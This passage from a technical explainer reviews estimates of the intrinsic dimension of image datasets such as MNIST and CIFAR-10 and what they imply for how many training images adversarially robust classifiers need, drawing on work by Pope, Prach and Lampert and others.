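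estimated k = 1 / (average of ln(T_m/T_j)).

For k = 2, the twentieth neighbour is typically about 4.5 times as far away as the first. For k = 26, it is only about 1.12 times as far, so the estimate depends on small differences in distance.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this estimator to standard datasets:

| Neighbours used (m) | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
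|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 26 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 21 | 38 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 43 |
| 20 | 13 | 19 | 26 | 43 |

All of these estimates are far below the ambient dimension, which is 784 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for the ImageNet photographs. The four datasets rank in the same order for every m. But the often-quoted estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10 uses 20 neighbours, and the estimate with three neighbours is half as large.

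To check the estimator, Pope and colleagues used images whose dimension has a known upper limit. They took a generative network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture, held most of the numbers at zero and let the rest vary. The intrinsic dimension of the pictures can't exceed the count of numbers that vary. For 10,000 generated pictures of basenji dogs, they obtained:

| Numbers that vary | Estimate, m = 3 | Estimate, m = 20 |
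|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 |

With 20 neighbours, the estimates are too high for small dimensions and then level off near 32. They may level off because the extra numbers barely change the pictures, or because 10,000 pictures are too few to reveal a higher dimension.

A second check suggests that having too few images is at least part of the reason. Pope and colleagues added random noise with a known number of dimensions to CIFAR-10 images. With 256 dimensions of noise, the true dimension is at least 256, but the estimate with five neighbours rose only from 21 to 27.6. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, it reached 197. An estimate in the twenties therefore does not rule out a true dimension in the hundreds.

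Other methods that use the distances or directions between nearby images give widely different results. Where the table below lists two numbers, the first is from Pope and colleagues and the second is from Haldar and colleagues. The row for local principal components is also from Haldar and colleagues, and the last two rows are from Pope and colleagues.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
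| Five neighbours, as above | 11 / 13 | 21 / 28 |
| Ratio of the two nearest distances | 15 / 15 | 11 / 32 |
| Main directions of variation in small neighbourhoods | 38 | 9 |
| Path lengths through chains of neighbours | 7 | 7 |
| Neighbour distances, corrected for curvature and uneven density | 25 | 96 |

For CIFAR-10, the estimates range from 7 to 96. The same method, based on the distances to an image's two nearest neighbors, gave 11 in one study and 32 in the other. Prach and Lampert obtained about 28 from how slowly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows.

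### Estimates from diffusion models

Newer estimators use diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Suppose the data lie on a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, and we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every point. For small s, the density of the noisy data at a point on the surface is proportional to s^(k − d). A plot of the log density against ln s is then a straight line with slope k − d, so measuring the slope gives k.

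Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found how to compute this slope directly from one trained diffusion model. They also describe an earlier method by Stanczuk and colleagues, which makes many copies of an image, adds a little noise to each, and records the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy. These directions are perpendicular to the surface, so the surface's dimension is d minus the number of independent directions. The recommended number of noisy copies is 4d, or 12,288 for one CIFAR-10 image.

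Diffusion models can give much higher estimates than neighbour distances do. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the MNIST digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, whereas Pope and colleagues estimated 13 or less for the whole dataset. It also cites later work that found the neighbour-based estimates to be far too low.

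Diffusion-based estimates also have weaknesses. Kamkari and colleagues found that the estimates for natural images change with the architecture of the diffusion model. They recommend using the estimates to measure relative complexity, since they rise and fall with the size of the compressed image file. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) used a related method on CIFAR-10 and three collections of faces and animals. The estimate depended on the noise level, and the level chosen was the one that gave the lowest dimension.

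Some of the disagreement probably arises because the dimension of real image data depends on the scale at which it is measured. Slight variations in texture or pen pressure add many dimensions at small distances but hardly affect the distances between different images. Neighbour-based methods can only detect variation at the scale of the gaps between training images, while diffusion models can respond to much finer variation. The relevant scale for the covering argument is the size of the cells, which is determined by the separation and the attack radius.

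### Dimension, learning and robustness

Pope and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They trained networks to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. When more of the generator's random inputs varied, the networks needed more examples to reach the same error on unperturbed images. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels per side made little difference. However, Haldar and colleagues found that higher resolution made ordinary networks easier to fool with sup-norm attacks.

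Konz and Mazurowski likewise found that test loss without an attack tends to increase with a dataset's estimated dimension, for both natural and medical images. Their theoretical bound on the loss is proportional to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of training images and k is the dimension, because the distance to the nearest training image shrinks at that rate. With k = 26, halving the bound would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as many images. Networks improve much faster than that on real data, so the bound is of little use for estimating how many images they need.

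The clearest correlation between dimension and robust accuracy involves a property of the networks, not of the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measured, for 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension of the set of inputs that each network confidently assigns to a class. This set has an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary network with no robust accuracy, and about 250 for the most robust networks. The natural images of one class have a dimension of about 10. Because all 18 networks classify the same kind of images, the comparison cannot show how the dimension of the data affects robust learning.

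*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that data dimension is the main cause. In experiments on constructed datasets, the margin of a linear classifier predicted robustness better than dimension did. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, describes work in which penalizing steep gradients reduced the effect of the number of input coordinates. None of these studies varied the intrinsic dimension to measure its effect on how many examples robust learning needs.

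### Nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10

Half the smallest distance between classes in the CIFAR-10 training set is r = 0.106, and the usual radius is ε = 0.031. With these values, robustness multiplies the nearest-neighbour bound on the number of examples by (1/(1 − ε/r))^k = 1.413^k. This factor is about 8,000 for k = 26, but it depends heavily on the estimate of k. It is 11 for the lowest estimate in the table, 64,000 for k = 32 and about 3 × 10¹⁴ for k = 96. The true r may also be below 0.106, because the smallest distance can only fall as more images are added, and a smaller r would raise the factor.

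Yang and colleagues' random-label experiment shows how far CIFAR-10 is from meeting the bound's conditions. With random labels, the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label was 0.475. About nine in ten training images have a different label, so the average distance to the nearest training image of any kind must be only slightly smaller. The bound guarantees a robust prediction if an image of the same class lies within 2(r − ε) = 0.15. A typical test image is about three times that far from its nearest neighbour.

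If distances shrink like n^(−1/26), reducing the average from 0.475 to 0.15 would take about 10¹³ times as many images. Standard accuracy requires a distance of only 0.212, which would take about a billion times as many. These requirements differ by a factor of about 8,000, but neither is feasible. Prach and Lampert reached a similar conclusion for Euclidean distance. With k = 28, they estimate that nearest neighbours at a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

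A one-nearest-neighbour classifier on raw CIFAR-10 pixels labels roughly 35% to 40% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 99.5% for the best networks. Networks reach high standard accuracy with a tiny fraction of the images that the nearest-neighbour guarantee requires, so they must use regularities other than closeness in pixel space. The factor of 8,000 is the increase in samples needed for robustness with a method that works poorly on these images, and there is no reason to expect the same factor for networks.

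MNIST supports this conclusion. At ε = 0.1, its measured separation gives a factor of about 61 if k = 13, but about a billion if k = 66, which is the diffusion-based estimate for the digit 1. Yet adversarially trained networks reach 97% robust accuracy at this radius with only 60,000 images.

### Sparsity in pixels and in other bases

The results on sparse weights would apply directly if a few pixels determined the label. MNIST inputs are sparse, since 81% of their pixels are black, but a classifier may need to put weight on most of the pixels because different digits cover different ones.

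Photographs are closer to sparse after a change of basis. *Principal components* are perpendicular directions in pixel space. The first captures as much of the variation between images as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. Prach and Lampert found that in CIFAR-10, the first 16 of the 3,072 components account for 72% of the variance and the first 512 account for 98%. Wavelets, which are localized patterns of light and dark at several scales, also describe most photographs with relatively few large coefficients, and some image compression formats rely on this.

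Weights that are sparse in the new basis can still be dense on pixels. A classifier that uses only one coefficient in that basis computes it as b·x, where b is a pattern of length 1 spread over the pixels, so its pixel weights are the entries of b. A sup-norm adversary can change the coefficient by up to ε‖b‖₁, which is ε√s if the pattern covers s pixel values equally. At ε = 8/255, this is 0.06 for a pattern on four pixel values and 1.7 for a pattern on all 3,072, which is the largest change possible for any pixel weights of length 1.

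The effect of such a shift depends on how much the coefficient varies between images. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so the total variance is about 192. The first 16 components then have a typical standard deviation of 2.9, and a sup-norm adversary can shift each by at most 0.6 standard deviations. Components 513 to 3,072 together account for only 2% of the variance, so each has a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the entries of such a component are spread over the image like random noise, the adversary can shift it by about 1.4, or about 36 standard deviations. Sparsity in this basis would help against sup-norm attacks only if the label depended mainly on the large components.

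### Useful components that are too small

Prach and Lampert tested which components networks rely on. They kept only a chosen set of components of every CIFAR-10 image, turned the result back into pixels and trained two networks on it, one ordinary and one *1-Lipschitz*. A 1-Lipschitz network's list of class scores can't change by more than the input does, in Euclidean length. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation, so a correct answer is provably safe at radius ε if its score leads every other by more than √2·ε. The *certified accuracy* is the share of test images that meet this condition, and it is never above the true robust accuracy. Prach and Lampert used a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14 in the Euclidean norm, well below the customary 0.5.

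| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The small components alone are enough for 85% standard accuracy, but the 1-Lipschitz network trained on them has a certified accuracy no better than guessing the same class for every image. Even the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, allow 39% standard accuracy. An ordinary network can fit the training images almost perfectly using only the largest 16 components, but it labels just 43% of test images correctly.

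The dataset with components 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 resembles Prach and Lampert's hypercube construction, in which the large features are hard to learn from and a tiny feature reveals the label. Ordinary training does nearly as well on this dataset as on one that has 98% of the variance. Certified accuracy is only 35% on this dataset, compared with 62% on the full images, so most of what the robust network learns from the full images must depend on components 17 to 512.

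Images only partly resemble the hypercube construction, in which the adversary can erase the small feature completely. By the estimate above, the part of an image in components 513 to 3,072 has a typical length of about 2, some 14 times the attack radius. The adversary can overwhelm any one of these components but can't erase them all at once. Their small size therefore doesn't rule out a robust classifier that combines many of them, although the training method did not find one. The part in the last 1,024 components has a typical length of only about 0.2, so an attack of 0.14 can remove most of it.

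Prach and Lampert also ruled out two other explanations for low certified accuracy: that 1-Lipschitz networks are too limited to fit the data, and that their architecture prevents them from generalizing. When trained without data augmentation, which adds cropped and flipped copies of the images, such a network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, seven times the usual radius. The same architecture reached 93.2% standard accuracy with one setting of the loss function, though its certified accuracy was then zero. Another setting gave 61.7% certified accuracy and 76.8% standard accuracy.

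### How robust accuracy grows with more images

If a shortage of data causes the problem, more data should reduce it. Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets so that every run used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the dataset raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. More computation on a fixed set of images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

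The same experiment on other datasets showed different parts of what looks like an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, certified accuracy barely rose at first, and on MNIST it flattened as it approached 100%. On all three datasets, a convolutional network and a fully connected one reached similar certified accuracy after long training. This is surprising because convolutional networks, which process every part of an image in the same way, are usually much better at standard image classification.

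These figures allow a crude estimate of the sample-complexity gap on CIFAR-10. With all 50,000 images, standard accuracy is 94% and certified accuracy is 62%. If certified accuracy kept rising by 5 points per doubling, it would reach 94% after 6.4 doublings, which is about 84 times as many images. The curve will probably flatten before then, which would make the gap larger. But true robust accuracy can be higher than certified accuracy, and better training methods could need fewer images. The estimated factor of 84 applies only to this small Euclidean radius, but it is far below 8,000.

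Results with additional images suggest that the curve does flatten. Researchers often enlarge CIFAR-10 with pictures from a diffusion model trained to imitate it. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite used a million such pictures and reached 78.1% certified accuracy. Adding that many pictures amounts to 4.4 doublings of the original dataset, so a gain of 5 points per doubling would have predicted 84%. The comparison is rough because this network also had a different design. Generated pictures are also not equivalent to new photographs, and a model trained on 940 million images filtered the ones used here.

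Prach and Lampert suggest two reasons why accuracy might rise by a constant amount per doubling of the training set. One is that only a few training images, such as the closest ones, affect the prediction for a given test image. The chance that the nth training image is among them is then proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these chances grows like ln n. The other reason concerns the distance to the nearest training image. If this distance is proportional to n^(−1/k), it falls almost linearly with ln n as long as ln n is much smaller than k. With k = 28, each doubling reduces the distance by about 2.4%. They confirmed the slow decline in distance on CIFAR-10, but the link between distance and certified accuracy remains a conjecture.

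### Current robust accuracy

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under sup-norm attacks of radius 8/255 has risen from 47% in 2018 to 75.28% for the best network in Bunzel's 2026 survey. That network's standard accuracy is 18 points higher. The 18 networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* include two from 2020, with robust accuracies of 43.21% and 60.04%, and one from 2023 with 71.07%.

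On ImageNet, researchers usually allow the adversary only half that radius, 4/255, and the best published robust accuracy in 2024 was about 60%. The task is harder in one respect because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The 82% on Restricted ImageNet is not comparable to this 60%, because that dataset has nine classes and the radius was 0.005, less than a third of 4/255.

Extra images alone may not close the remaining difference on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert cite a 2024 study of how sup-norm robustness grows with data and model size. It concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take far more computation than training a large language model did at the time.
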